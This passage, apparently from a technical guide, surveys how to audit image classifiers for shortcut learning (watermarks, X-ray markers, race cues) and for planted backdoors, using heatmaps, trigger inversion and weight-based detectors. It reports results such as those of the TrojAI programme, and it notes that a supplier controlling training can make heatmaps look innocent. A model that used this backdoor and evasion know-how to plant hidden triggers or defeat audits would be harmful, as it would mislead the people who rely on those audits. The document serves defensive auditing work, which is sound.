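An early method of this kind is spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) tried it on two image classifiers in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions, and researchers use the name for models that get the right answer from a shortcut. The images came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs of 20 kinds of object. One model was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that applies a linear model to statistics of small image patches, and the other was a deep network. Their average precision on horses was 80.5% and 81.6%, so their scores gave no reason to suspect either of using a shortcut.

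The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the model's output and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. If $z_{ij}$ is what neuron $i$ contributes to neuron $j$ in the layer above, then neuron $i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

A neuron with a relevance of 0.9 whose two inputs contribute 2 and 1 passes 0.6 to the first and 0.3 to the second.

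For some horse photographs, the Fisher vector model's heatmap was brightest in the lower left corner, on a copyright watermark. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one because they came from the same horse-themed website, and nobody had noticed in years of using the collection as a benchmark. The model no longer detected a horse after Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the watermark out of a horse picture, but it did detect one when they added the watermark to a picture of a sports car on a meadow. The deep network's prediction hardly changed when the watermark was removed.

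They had found the watermark by looking at individual heatmaps. SpRAy automates most of that work:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of one class.
2. Shrink each heatmap to a grid of 20 by 20 cells, adding up the relevance in each cell.
3. Link each heatmap to the few others that are most like it.
4. Work out from the pattern of links how many separate groups there are.
5. Show the groups to a person, who decides what the images in each have in common.

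The fourth step uses a matrix $L = D - W$. The entry $W_{ij}$ is 1 if heatmaps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with each heatmap's number of links. The number of zero eigenvalues of $L$ equals the number of groups with no links between them. For example, if two linked heatmaps highlight a watermark, two other linked heatmaps highlight a horse, and there are no links between the pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Real groups usually overlap a little. If a weak link with a weight of 0.1 joins the two pairs, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. Only one is now zero, but the jump after the second value, called the eigengap, still indicates two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalized version of $L$, which allows comparisons between classes of different sizes.

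SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector model's horse heatmaps. In one, the heat was on the horse and rider, and in another it was on hurdles and other signs of a riding event. In the other two it was on the watermark, with portrait pictures in one group and landscape pictures in the other. For the deep network's heatmaps, and for the photographs themselves, the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single group. The four groups therefore reflected how the Fisher vector model used the photographs, not just differences among the photographs.

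People already knew about the horse shortcut that SpRAy recovered. A better test was the deep network's use of image borders to recognize aeroplanes, which people had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes. The network needed square images, so the software had filled the space around each photograph by repeating its border pixels. Around an aeroplane this usually produced plain blue bands, and SpRAy found a group of heatmaps with the heat on the top and bottom edges. Lapuschkin and colleagues then made the images square in other ways, by cropping, mirroring, or filling the space with sky blue, a random colour or random noise. All of these lowered the average aeroplane score, and noise lowered it most. The network still relied mainly on the aeroplanes themselves, which may be why nobody had noticed the borders.

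Preprocessing can introduce shortcuts into medical images too. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies SpRAy to brain scans and traces a shortcut to the software step that removes the skull from the image.

SpRAy works best when a model uses a cue on only some images and the cue appears in a consistent position. The watermark formed two groups because its position depended on the shape of the picture, and a hospital tag that could be in any corner might be split between more. A cue that the model uses on every image may not form a separate group. The Fisher vector model recognized almost all boats by the water around them, and SpRAy found only one or two weakly separated groups in the boat heatmaps. The model's reliance on plain sky for aeroplanes was visible in a two-dimensional plot of the heatmaps but much less apparent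 in the eigenvalues. The auditor also has to choose the number of groups. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which extends SpRAy to larger collections, calls this decision critical.

### The COVID-19 classifiers

An auditor can also look for an unknown shortcut by testing the model on data from elsewhere. If its performance falls, the auditor has reason to look for a cue that works only in the original data. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, combined this approach with heatmaps, generated images and edits to individual X-rays. They trained their own networks, following the approach of several then-recent publications, rather than auditing finished products.

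Their first dataset followed the common practice of the time, taking positive and negative images from different sources. It had 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from the NIH Clinical Center and 408 with COVID-19 that others had collected from scientific articles and websites. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The second dataset had 96,270 negative and 1,596 positive images from hospitals in and around Valencia, Spain. Networks trained on the first dataset did well on new images from the same sources but lost about half of their predictive performance on the Spanish ones. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the first dataset, although using images from a single region had seemed safer.

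A drop like this can have other causes, and DeGrave and colleagues checked several. Simpler models showed the same drop, as did a network trained to predict only COVID-19 instead of 15 conditions at once. The positive images in the first dataset might also have shown more obvious disease, since authors choose clear examples for their articles. But the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

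The external test did not show which cues were responsible, so DeGrave and colleagues used expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, where COVID-19 is visible. Many also highlighted the letters that mark left and right, arrows that authors had drawn for publication, the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't routinely look for COVID-19 in any of these other places.

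They then trained a CycleGAN, a pair of networks that learns to convert images between two kinds, to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The generated images differed from the originals in the lungs, as one would hope, but also in the left and right markers and the brightness at the borders. This method can reveal cues that no heatmap would highlight because they are absent from the original image. However, a CycleGAN learns how two sets of images differ, and a classifier may not use every difference. The classifiers did assign the altered images to the new class, but because the lungs had changed too, this result doesn't show how much they relied on signs of disease and how much on shortcuts.

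By editing single features, the researchers confirmed that the networks responded to particular cues. They swapped the markers between a COVID-19-positive and a COVID-19-negative X-ray and compared the effect with 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size. The log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, making the predicted odds about a million times higher. Only four of the random swaps raised them more. For the positive image, the log odds fell by 5.63, more than in any random swap. In another negative X-ray, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, raised the log odds by 6.57. The heatmap highlighted the shoulders only after the move. Because these results are for individual images, they don't show how often the networks respond this way across the population.

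DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. The drop in performance on external data supports this directly, but their argument about the performance that remained is less direct. They show that a network can recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, and that differences in patients' positioning also carry over. Shortcuts could therefore account for some of the remaining performance, though how much is unknown. This means a good result at a second hospital can't rule out a shortcut. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites shortcut learning as a major reason for the lack of clinically viable COVID-19 imaging models that a review found a year into the pandemic.

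### Different forms of the same shortcut

Sometimes the auditor suspects an attribute such as the patient's sex but doesn't know how it shows up in the images. OSCAR, described in the previous section, compares the suspect model with one trained to predict the attribute and produces a single map for the whole dataset. If the model uses one region in some images and a different region in others, that map can blur them together. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) keep a separate map for each image and then sort the images into groups.

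As in OSCAR, the suspect, attribute and reference models each rank the regions of an image by their heat. The software calculates how far the suspect model's ranking of each region departs from what the reference model's ranking would predict, and does the same for the attribute model. After standardizing these departures to $z_{1,i}$ and $z_{2,i}$ for region $i$, it multiplies them to get the region's shortcut contribution:

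$$c_i = z_{1,i}\,z_{2,i}, \qquad \rho = \frac{1}{R-1}\sum_{i=1}^{R} c_i$$

Here $R$ is the number of regions and $\rho$ is the partial correlation between the suspect and attribute models. If both models rank the lower chest higher than predicted, by 1.5 and 1.2, its contribution is 1.8. But a region that both rank lower than predicted, by 1.0 and 0.8, also has a positive contribution, 0.8. A bright region on the map is therefore not always important to the suspect model, as Achara and colleagues acknowledge.

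Swapping the attribute and reference models gives a second map, of task contributions, which shows where the suspect model agrees with the reference model. The software joins the positive parts of the two maps and looks for patterns that recur across images. In the main experiments, it did this with non-negative matrix factorization, describing each image as a mixture of eight patterns.

Achara and colleagues tried this on five datasets, building a correlation into the training images of each. The table gives the results for a vision transformer. The accuracy gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the model's accuracy on the best and worst of the four combinations of label and attribute.

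| Task | Attribute | Training images that fit the correlation | Accuracy gap | Reduction after one intervention | Reduction after five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair in portraits (CelebA) | Sex | 90% | 23.7 | 4.0 | 9.8 |
| Fluid around the lungs (CheXpert) | Sex | 90% | 36.9 | 12.8 | 20.3 |
| Land birds and waterbirds (Waterbirds) | Background | 98% | 41.6 | 9.7 | 17.7 |
| Tumours in tissue samples (Camelyon17) | Medical centre | 97% | 31.6 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
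| Melanoma in skin images (ISIC2019) | Image source | 80% | 38.2 | 7.4 | 6.5 |

As in the OSCAR experiments, the interventions weakened internal features from regions with a high shortcut contribution and strengthened those from regions with a high task contribution. Interventions using randomly shuffled maps had little effect or widened the gap, so the locations mattered. With a ResNet-50, a single intervention reduced the gap by 7.7 points on the portraits, but by 0.1 on the chest X-rays and 1.0 on the skin images, both smaller than the variation between separately trained models.

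Masking parts of the image gave mixed results. Covering the regions with the highest task contributions usually lowered accuracy sharply. On the bird photographs, for example, the ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 26.5 points, compared with 8.7 when random regions were covered. If the shortcut maps were equally good, covering the regions they mark should have narrowed the accuracy gap. This happened for the chest X-rays with some versions of the map, but for the tissue samples the gap grew by 4 to 10 points. Achara and colleagues suggest that differences in staining, colour and texture between medical centres are spread over the whole image and hard to isolate. Weakening the shortcut features alone did not reliably reduce the gap on the tissue and skin images either, so some of the improvement in the table probably came from strengthening the task features.

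The groups may be more useful for choosing which images to inspect. Achara and colleagues measured each group's error rate on half of the test images and used those rates to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest 20% of those images contained well over 20% of the errors. In one group of portraits, the model was wrong on nine of the ten most typical images, most of which showed blond men.

Like OSCAR, the method needs a named attribute and images labelled with it. It can find unsuspected forms of a suspected shortcut, so it only partly addresses claim 4, that the model relies on no unlisted shortcut. Achara and colleagues propose first using software to find groups of images with unusually high error rates, then using those groups to suggest attributes and testing the attributes one at a time.

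### Cues with no place in the image

A patient's race is one cue that may be everywhere in an image. Radiologists can't recognize it from an X-ray, but *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) reports that networks trained on chest X-rays identified patients who described themselves as Black with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, and of 0.96 to 0.98 at other hospitals. This preprint was later published as *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022).

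Obvious explanations did not account for this. Body mass index predicted race with an AUC of at most 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses predicted it with an AUC of at most 0.61. Bone density differs on average between racial groups, but removing the brightest part of the image, which includes bone, left the AUC at 0.94 to 0.96.

Five radiologists examined Grad-CAM heatmaps for the networks, and no region consistently stood out. When the researchers covered the highlighted region of each chest X-ray, the AUC fell only slightly and stayed above 0.86. They also divided each X-ray into nine squares and trained new networks with one square missing. The AUC for distinguishing White patients from others was 0.90 or 0.91 whichever square they removed. When they kept only one square, the AUC ranged from 0.60 for the bottom centre to 0.88 for the top centre.

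Filtering the images gave a similar result. Networks trained on low-pass filtered images, which keep broad shapes but lose fine detail, recognized race well until the blurring became obvious. Networks also recognized race after high-pass filtering, which keeps only fine detail, even when the filtering was so strong that the radiologists could not tell that the picture was an X-ray.

The researchers trained new networks for the filters and the squares, so these experiments show where information about race is available, but not which part of it the original network used. Covering the highlighted region did test the original network, and also indicated that the information was spread out.

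These networks had all learned to predict race, but an audit usually concerns a model that predicts disease. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease, froze its internal features and trained a new final layer to predict race from them. The new layer reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. They conclude that such models are likely to use race in their decisions, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because a network can contain information that it doesn't use. An auditor would learn more from comparing the disease model's errors across racial groups.

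The finding may not extend to every kind of medical image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart. Their predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well between institutions. The networks seemed to infer race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

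Sharpness and contrast have no location either. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* trains each network to respond to one such property, then applies it to a dataset. If a network that responds only to sharpness can separate the patients with COVID-19 from those without, sharpness is a possible shortcut. This happened with both sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The method examines the data, so it works before anyone has trained a diagnostic model, but someone has to think of the property first. The auditor can follow up a positive result by changing the sharpness of whole images and checking whether the model's diagnoses change.

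### What the highlighted region means to the model

Even a precise heatmap can leave the cue unclear. If the heat is on a marker in the corner of an X-ray, the model may be responding to the marker's letters, its metal or the dark film around it. Concept relevance propagation (2023) extends LRP to help distinguish such cues. As it traces relevance back from the output, it keeps the relevance of one chosen channel (a feature map inside the network) and sets the others in that layer to zero. The resulting heatmap shows which parts of the image contributed to the output through that channel. To find out what the channel responds to, the auditor looks at other images in which it was highly relevant. If they all contain white letters, wherever these appear on the film, the cue is probably the letters.

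*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* lists these concept heatmaps as a possible input for SpRAy. Using them could help when two cues occupy the same place, because their ordinary heatmaps may look alike.

A large network has thousands of channels, too many to examine by hand. SemanticLens (2025) passes the example images for each channel through a second model, such as CLIP, trained to match pictures with captions. The auditor can then search for channels by typing a phrase like "text on an X-ray", or list the channels that match none of the features a doctor would expect. In melanoma classifiers, SemanticLens compared what the channels represent with the criteria dermatologists use and found channels tied to spurious cues.

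People still have to name what a set of example images has in common and, with SemanticLens, draw up the list of acceptable features. A channel can also respond to several unrelated things, or to something CLIP has no good description for, such as a scanner's noise pattern. A channel's name is only a hypothesis about its role, which the auditor can test by switching the channel off and by adding white letters to X-rays that have none.

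These questions matter more when many classifiers share the same features. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data, often without labels, that other developers adapt to their own tasks. Kauffmann and co-workers reported in 2025 that shortcuts are widespread in image models trained without labels, and that classifiers built on them lose accuracy when the data change. A hospital could therefore inherit a shortcut that is not in its own training images, and counting how often tags and diagnoses occur together in those images would not reveal it. A model trained without labels has no class score for a heatmap to explain, so the auditor has to explain something else, such as why the model represents two images as similar, or wait until someone has added a classifier.

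### Recognizing a failed search

Diffuse heatmaps are one sign that a search has failed. If the heat is in a different place on each image, or covers most of each image, the model may be using a cue with no fixed location, or the attribution method may not suit the model. More heatmaps of the same kind won't show which. The auditor can instead try edits to the whole image, such as blurring it or changing its contrast, and compare accuracy between hospitals, scanners and patient groups.

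Groups that depend on the settings are also suspect. Lapuschkin and colleagues show this with artificial data drawn from four overlapping distributions. The eigengap correctly indicated four groups when the overlap was slight, but no clear gap remained when it was heavy. Software will still divide such data into as many groups as the user requests. In the horse and aeroplane analyses, however, grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 cells gave much the same results as the 20 by 20 grid. An auditor can repeat the analysis with other grids, with random halves of the images and with a second attribution method, and discard groups that don't reappear.

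A stable group can still lead to a wrong explanation. The deep network performed better on horse photographs that included a hurdle, but its heatmaps highlighted the horses and their riders. It may have been responding to the unusually tall, narrow shape of a horse in mid-jump, rather than using the hurdles, as the Fisher vector model did. Painting out the hurdles would test these two explanations more directly than the heatmaps do.

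When a search finds no shortcuts, the result is hard to interpret unless the auditor knows how often the search finds shortcuts that exist. The auditor can estimate this by training copies of the model with planted shortcuts and asking a colleague who doesn't know what they are to search for them. If the colleague finds 14 out of 20, the search has a detection rate of about 70%, but only for shortcuts like the planted ones.

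## Testing for a backdoor

The searches in the previous section work on ordinary images because those images contain the shortcut. Ordinary images rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so the value of a heatmap depends on whether the auditor has any triggered images. A hospital might have some if its knee classifier has made a few bizarre mistakes on otherwise normal films, and the auditor can try to locate the trigger in those films. Without triggered images, the auditor must first find out whether the model has a backdoor, which is much harder.

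### Locating the trigger in a triggered image

In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) planted backdoors in 36 networks and tested how well seven attribution methods located the triggers. Half of the networks had a single trigger, a grey square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide, either in the bottom right corner or at a random position. The other half had eight target classes each, with triggers that differed in texture, colour or shape. The researchers computed heatmaps for triggered ImageNet pictures that the network misclassified, then used edge detection to draw a rectangle around the highlighted area.

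The two main scores for the rectangles were overlap and recovery rate. Overlap is the area the rectangle and the trigger share, divided by the total area they cover together. Recovery rate is the share of pictures that return to the correct class when the pixels inside the rectangle are replaced with those from the original picture.

A heatmap method can do well on one of these scores and badly on the other. For a ResNet-50 with a 20-pixel trigger in the corner, Grad-CAM had an average overlap of only 0.16 but a recovery rate of 100%. For a VGG-16 with a 40-pixel trigger in the corner, the average overlap was 0.17 but the recovery rate was 13%. On the ResNet-50 networks, the highlighted area tended to cover the whole trigger and much of the area around it. For example, a rectangle of 50 by 50 pixels around a 20-pixel trigger has an overlap of 400/2,500 = 0.16. On VGG-16, Grad-CAM highlighted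 only a small area inside the trigger. A rectangle of 16 by 17 pixels inside a 40-pixel trigger, for example, has an overlap of 272/1,600 = 0.17. An auditor could use either heatmap to locate the trigger, but only the larger rectangle would remove all of it.

The table shows recovery rates for the networks with a single trigger, averaged over the six combinations of size and position. Feature ablation divides the picture into groups of pixels and alters one group at a time.

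| Attribution method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 68% | 67% | 87% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70% | 78% | 72% |
| Grad-CAM | 39% | 88% | 52% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 72% | 88% | 62% |
| Occlusion | 44% | 60% | 71% |
| Feature ablation | 64% | 75% | 73% |
| LIME | 81% | 85% | 79% |

LIME was the most consistent method, while Grad-CAM's results depended heavily on the network. Occlusion did badly when a 60-pixel trigger could be anywhere, with a recovery rate of 9% on VGG-16 and 15% on ResNet-50. Lin and colleagues blame the fixed steps in which the covering square moves. LIME's average overlap ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 across the 36 networks, so their conclusion that only LIME can uncover the entire trigger is too generous. They also found that even when the rectangle is almost perfect, a small remnant of the trigger can be enough to cause the wrong answer.

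An auditor could not easily repeat the recovery test on a hospital's suspicious films, because the test requires the same film without the trigger. Filling the rectangle with pixels from a similar film is a reasonable substitute, as long as the auditor makes the same edit elsewhere on the film as a control.

A grey square on a photograph is easy to spot without a heatmap. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, therefore compared heatmaps with a simple edge detector. They computed heatmaps with 16 attribution methods for pictures containing a trigger patch, and measured the correlation between each heatmap and the area that the patch covered. Most methods did little or no better than the edge detector, which uses no information about the network. A heatmap may therefore mark the patch because the patch stands out in the picture.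 A few bright pixels on the trigger could still be enough to alert an auditor, but the auditor might have noticed the patch anyway.

Triggers that people can't see are a better test of what heatmaps add. In *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks*, Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars (2026) planted three kinds of trigger in medical image classifiers. In brain scans, one trigger raised the value of the black background pixels from 0 to 1, and another slightly distorted the whole image. In photographs of skin, the trigger was pen marks like those doctors sometimes leave next to a mole. The first trigger worked on 100% of test images, and the other two each worked on 96%.

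The input gradient clearly highlighted the altered background of a brain scan, but Guided Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient highlighted other regions. Input×Gradient probably failed because it multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. If a background pixel has a value of 1 and a gradient of 0.02, its score is 0.02. A brain pixel with a value of 200 and a gradient of 0.001 scores 0.2, ten times as much, even though the network is far less sensitive to that pixel. Integrated gradients with a black baseline has the same weakness.

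All three methods highlighted the pen marks. The distortion was harder to assess because it has no location of its own. When Nikulins and colleagues added or removed pixels in order of their heatmap scores, the network's response was erratic, which they attribute to the trigger and the genuine anatomy occupying the same pixels. They present heatmaps of individual images without detection rates, so the study doesn't show how often each method works. The results are still a good reason for an auditor to use more than one method, including the plain input gradient.

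### Side effects on clean images

If the auditor has only clean images, a heatmap can reveal a backdoor only through side effects. The toy trigger pixel in an earlier section had none, but a backdoor in a trained network may have some. The network might respond weakly to the place where the trigger usually appears, or the training that planted the backdoor might have changed features that the network uses on every image.

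Nikulins and colleagues report a possible case, in which a backdoored network correctly detected a tumour in a clean scan but the input gradient partly highlighted the background. They interpret this as a clear sign that the network was checking for the trigger. However, they don't show a heatmap from a network trained without the backdoor, and such a network might also respond to the background, for example because the background outlines the head. Denain and Steinhardt designed their comparison with reference models to settle this question, but it missed some backdoors whichever attribution method they used.

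Heatmaps of clean images are more likely to show a trace of the backdoor if the trigger always appears in the same place. In Birchfield's experiment with a white marker, the heatmaps often highlighted the marker's corner even when it was empty. If the attacker varied the trigger's position during training, the backdoor isn't tied to one location, so heatmaps of clean images have no particular region to highlight.

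### A heatmap that doesn't depend on one image

Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Rethinking interpretation*, avoid the need for a triggered image by explaining a class instead of a picture. They search for one pattern $\nu$ that pushes the network towards class $c$ whatever picture it is combined with, and call the result an input-agnostic saliency map. In simplified form, the search solves

$$\min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}_{I}\big[\ell_c(\text{clip}(I-\nu))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \nu \rVert_2 \le \eta$$

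Here $I$ is a picture, $\ell_c$ is the training loss, which is low when the network is confident of class $c$, and "clip" keeps the pixel values within their normal range. The search starts from a black image and repeats these steps 650 times:

1. Subtract the current pattern from a batch of 128 pictures.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each picture and average the gradients.
3. Smooth the average using those from earlier rounds.
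4. Add the result to the pattern or subtract it, whichever makes class $c$ more likely.
5. If the norm of the pattern exceeds 30, scale the pattern down until its norm is 30.

The limit in the last step stops the search from succeeding with a few extreme pixels, so many pixels have to contribute, and recognisable shapes emerge. A separate stage then suppresses the parts of the pattern that the network's feature maps don't respond to. The whole cycle runs twice.

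Akhtar and Jalwana trained three VGG-16 networks with backdoors and computed maps for the classes that the triggers produced. The maps contained visible traces of the triggers. For example, one network classified any picture with a Nike logo as a "castle", and its map for that class showed traces of the logo.

This is more promising than an ordinary heatmap of a clean image, because the search can produce a pattern that none of the images contains. But the evidence is limited to three networks and some example pictures, all with visible triggers. The study gives no detection rate and doesn't test whether people who don't know the trigger would notice it among the other shapes in the map. Akhtar and Jalwana found that networks usually recognise the intended class from a map, but this doesn't test backdoor detection.

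The method is also slow. One map took about 14 minutes for a ResNet-50 and 19 minutes for a VGG-16 on a high-end graphics card of the time. An auditor could produce both maps for a two-class knee classifier in half an hour, but mapping all 1,000 ImageNet classes with a VGG-16 would take about 13 days.

### Trigger inversion

An input-agnostic map can include anything that the network associates with a class. Trigger inversion looks for something narrower, a small pattern that changes the answer on almost any image. It describes a candidate trigger by a mask $M$, which says which pixels to replace, and a pattern $\Delta$, which gives their new values. A typical search solves

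$$\min_{M,\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\ell_c\big((1-M)\odot x + M\odot\Delta\big)\big] + \lambda \lVert M \rVert_1$$

The first term is low when the network assigns the altered images to class $c$. The second term penalizes the size of the mask, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. Gradient descent, the method also used to train networks, adjusts $M$ and $\Delta$ while the network's weights stay fixed.

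Some pattern will make a network predict any given class, even if that pattern has to be a complete picture of the class, so the auditor needs a comparison. Neural Cleanse, an early version of the method, searches for a trigger for every class and compares their sizes. If nine of ten classes need a mask of about 1,000 pixels and the tenth needs only 60, the tenth is suspicious because changing so few pixels is enough to make the network predict it. A two-class knee classifier has no group of normal classes to compare with, so the auditor would have to run the same search on reference models.

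The auditor should then test the candidate pattern in the same way as a suspected shortcut, by adding it to images that the search did not use and comparing the results with those for random patterns of the same size. If the candidate changes the model's output to "arthritis" on 190 of 200 images of healthy knees and the random patterns do so on two or three, the auditor has found a serious fault, even if the pattern looks like noise.

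A classifier can fail a backdoor test even if nobody planted a backdoor. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, found that networks often develop similar weaknesses by themselves when they learn shortcuts from their training data. They call these weaknesses natural Trojans ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor). A classifier that had learned to rely on the hospital tag could fail the test for this reason. Whether the fault was planted matters for deciding whether to trust the supplier, but either kind of fault is a reason not to deploy the classifier.

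Casper and colleagues tested whether people can identify a trigger from patterns that software produces. They planted 12 backdoors in a ResNet-50. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face, four were styles applied to the whole picture, such as wood grain, and four were objects that occur naturally in photographs, such as a fork. The model tended to label a picture containing a fork as a "cicada". The researchers then used nine methods, including TABOR (a successor to Neural Cleanse), to generate or select patterns likely to produce the target class. For each method, 100 people looked at the patterns and tried to pick the trigger from eight options.

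Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time, and none worked for the styles. TABOR was among the worst. The best methods came from research on adversarial attacks. Two of them use an image generator to produce patches, and another searches a collection of natural images for patches with a similar effect.

A real audit would be harder in some ways, because this test gave the methods the target class and gave people a short list containing the right answer. Casper and colleagues also point out that planted backdoors tend to be unusually strong associations, so real faults may be harder to find. But an auditor can show that a pattern changes the model's answers without recognising the trigger. Casper and colleagues got poor results from TABOR, while Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful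 approach in their programme. This may be because the survey measured whether people could name the trigger, whereas the programme mostly scored whether software could detect that a model had one.

### Classifying a model by its weights

Weight analysis doesn't run the suspect model at all. It looks for statistical signs of a backdoor in the weights, after learning from other models that are known to be clean or backdoored. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, describe a simple version:

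1. Collect clean and backdoored models with the same architecture as the suspect.
2. Make their weights comparable by dividing each tensor (a block of weights, such as one layer's filters) by its standard deviation. If all the models were fine-tuned from one original model, also subtract the original's weights.
3. Find the 25 tensors that best separate clean from backdoored models in a trial on held-out models.
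4. Within those tensors, choose the 1,000 individual weights that best separate the two groups.
5. Train a linear classifier on these weights and apply it to the suspect.

The classifier multiplies each chosen weight $T_k$ by a coefficient $w_k$, adds a constant $b$, and converts the total to a probability that the model has a backdoor:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(\sum_k w_k T_k + b\right)}}$$

If only two weights are chosen, with values 0.6 and −0.2, then coefficients of 4 and −3 and a constant of −0.5 give a total of 2.5 and a probability of 0.92.

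Models trained from random starting weights require an extra step. Two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, so the hundredth weight in one may not correspond to the hundredth weight in the other. Huster and colleagues therefore sort the weights in each tensor from lowest to highest, so that (0.9, −0.4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9, −0.4) both become (−0.4, 0.1, 0.9). Sorting loses the position of each weight but makes the models comparable.

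It isn't clear why the method works. In one set of image classifiers, the average size of the weights was no better than chance at separating backdoored models from clean ones, although a backdoored model might be expected to have larger weights because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. A more flexible classifier that used the size of every tensor separately was right 64% of the time, so the sizes did contain some information, but Huster and colleagues had no strong explanation for this. Weight analysis gives an auditor a probability that a model has a backdoor, but it doesn't identify the trigger or the target class, or explain the result.

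### Results from the TrojAI programme

Reese and colleagues wrote the final report of TrojAI, a backdoor-detection programme that the American intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. In a typical round, research teams received labelled clean and backdoored models and submitted a detector. The National Institute of Standards and Technology ran the detectors on models it had withheld. The main score was first cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, and later the AUC for telling backdoored models from clean ones.

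Huster and colleagues report results for their own detector in three of the vision rounds. They tried seven versions of it, with and without steps such as sorting and subtraction.

| Round | Task | Labelled models | AUC, main version | AUC, all seven versions | AUC, best other entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 144 | 0.96 | 0.90–0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | 288 | 0.99 | 0.93–0.99 | 0.96 |
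| 13 | Object detection | 121 | 0.52 | 0.51–0.56 | 0.93 |

Weight analysis was nearly perfect in rounds 10 and 11 but close to guessing in round 13, because that round's withheld models had different triggers and came from a different distribution than the training models. Only one entry in round 13 had an AUC above 0.8, and it used a form of trigger inversion. Round 13 is the closest of the three to a real audit, since an auditor can't assume an attacker will use the triggers in the auditor's training set.

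Weight analysis can sometimes detect a backdoor whose trigger differs from the one used in training. In a separate experiment with small networks that classify pictures of clothing, Huster and colleagues trained the detector on one trigger and tested it on another. With sorted weights, the AUC was between 0.83 and 1.00. The experiment used only two triggers, a checkerboard and a faint watermark, so it supports a limited claim about unfamiliar triggers.

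Whether sorting helps also depends on how the suspect model was trained. Among models trained from random weights, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for networks that read handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 for vision transformers trained on traffic signs. For the ResNet models in round 11, which were fine-tuned from a common model, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 in an analysis by architecture, although the sorted version still scored 0.99 on the round's leaderboard. An auditor who doesn't know how the supplier trained the model should test both the sorted and unsorted versions on planted faults before choosing one.

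Another obstacle is that the detector generally needs about 50 labelled models of the right architecture to train on. For the knee classifier, this could mean training dozens of networks on X-rays, many of them with backdoors, to audit a single product. Reese and colleagues add that backdoors are harder to detect in the weights of a network with much more capacity than its task requires, because changes to unneeded weights look like ordinary variation. A ResNet-50 that only has to sort knees into two classes may have such excess capacity.

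Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models with good references. Trigger inversion takes much more computing but held up better as models grew. It was also better suited to models trained from scratch, while weight analysis was better for fine-tuned ones. Neither approach transferred easily between domains, so a good result for photographs doesn't guarantee one for X-rays, let alone for language models.

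A TrojAI team from SRI International, a research institute, also used attributions. It looked for anomalies in attribution and attention patterns (attention is the weight that a transformer gives to each part of its input). A detector analyzes these patterns, so nobody has to judge a heatmap by eye. That could be an advantage, since Cardozo and colleagues' classifier found differences between heatmaps that people would probably have missed. We can't tell from the table whether it is, because Huster and colleagues don't name the teams behind the best of the other entries.

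As in the search for rare triggered images, false alarms can outnumber detections when few models have a backdoor. If 1% of supplied models have one, and a detector flags 90% of those and 10% of clean models, only about 8% of the flagged models have a backdoor. A flag is therefore a reason to search for a trigger, but accusing the supplier on that basis alone would be unfair.

### Choosing tests by access

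All of these tests have limits when the supplier is the suspect. A supplier who controls training can produce a model whose heatmaps look innocent. And under standard cryptographic assumptions, there can be backdoors that no efficient test can find. An auditor can still look for the less sophisticated ones, in a way that depends on the available access:

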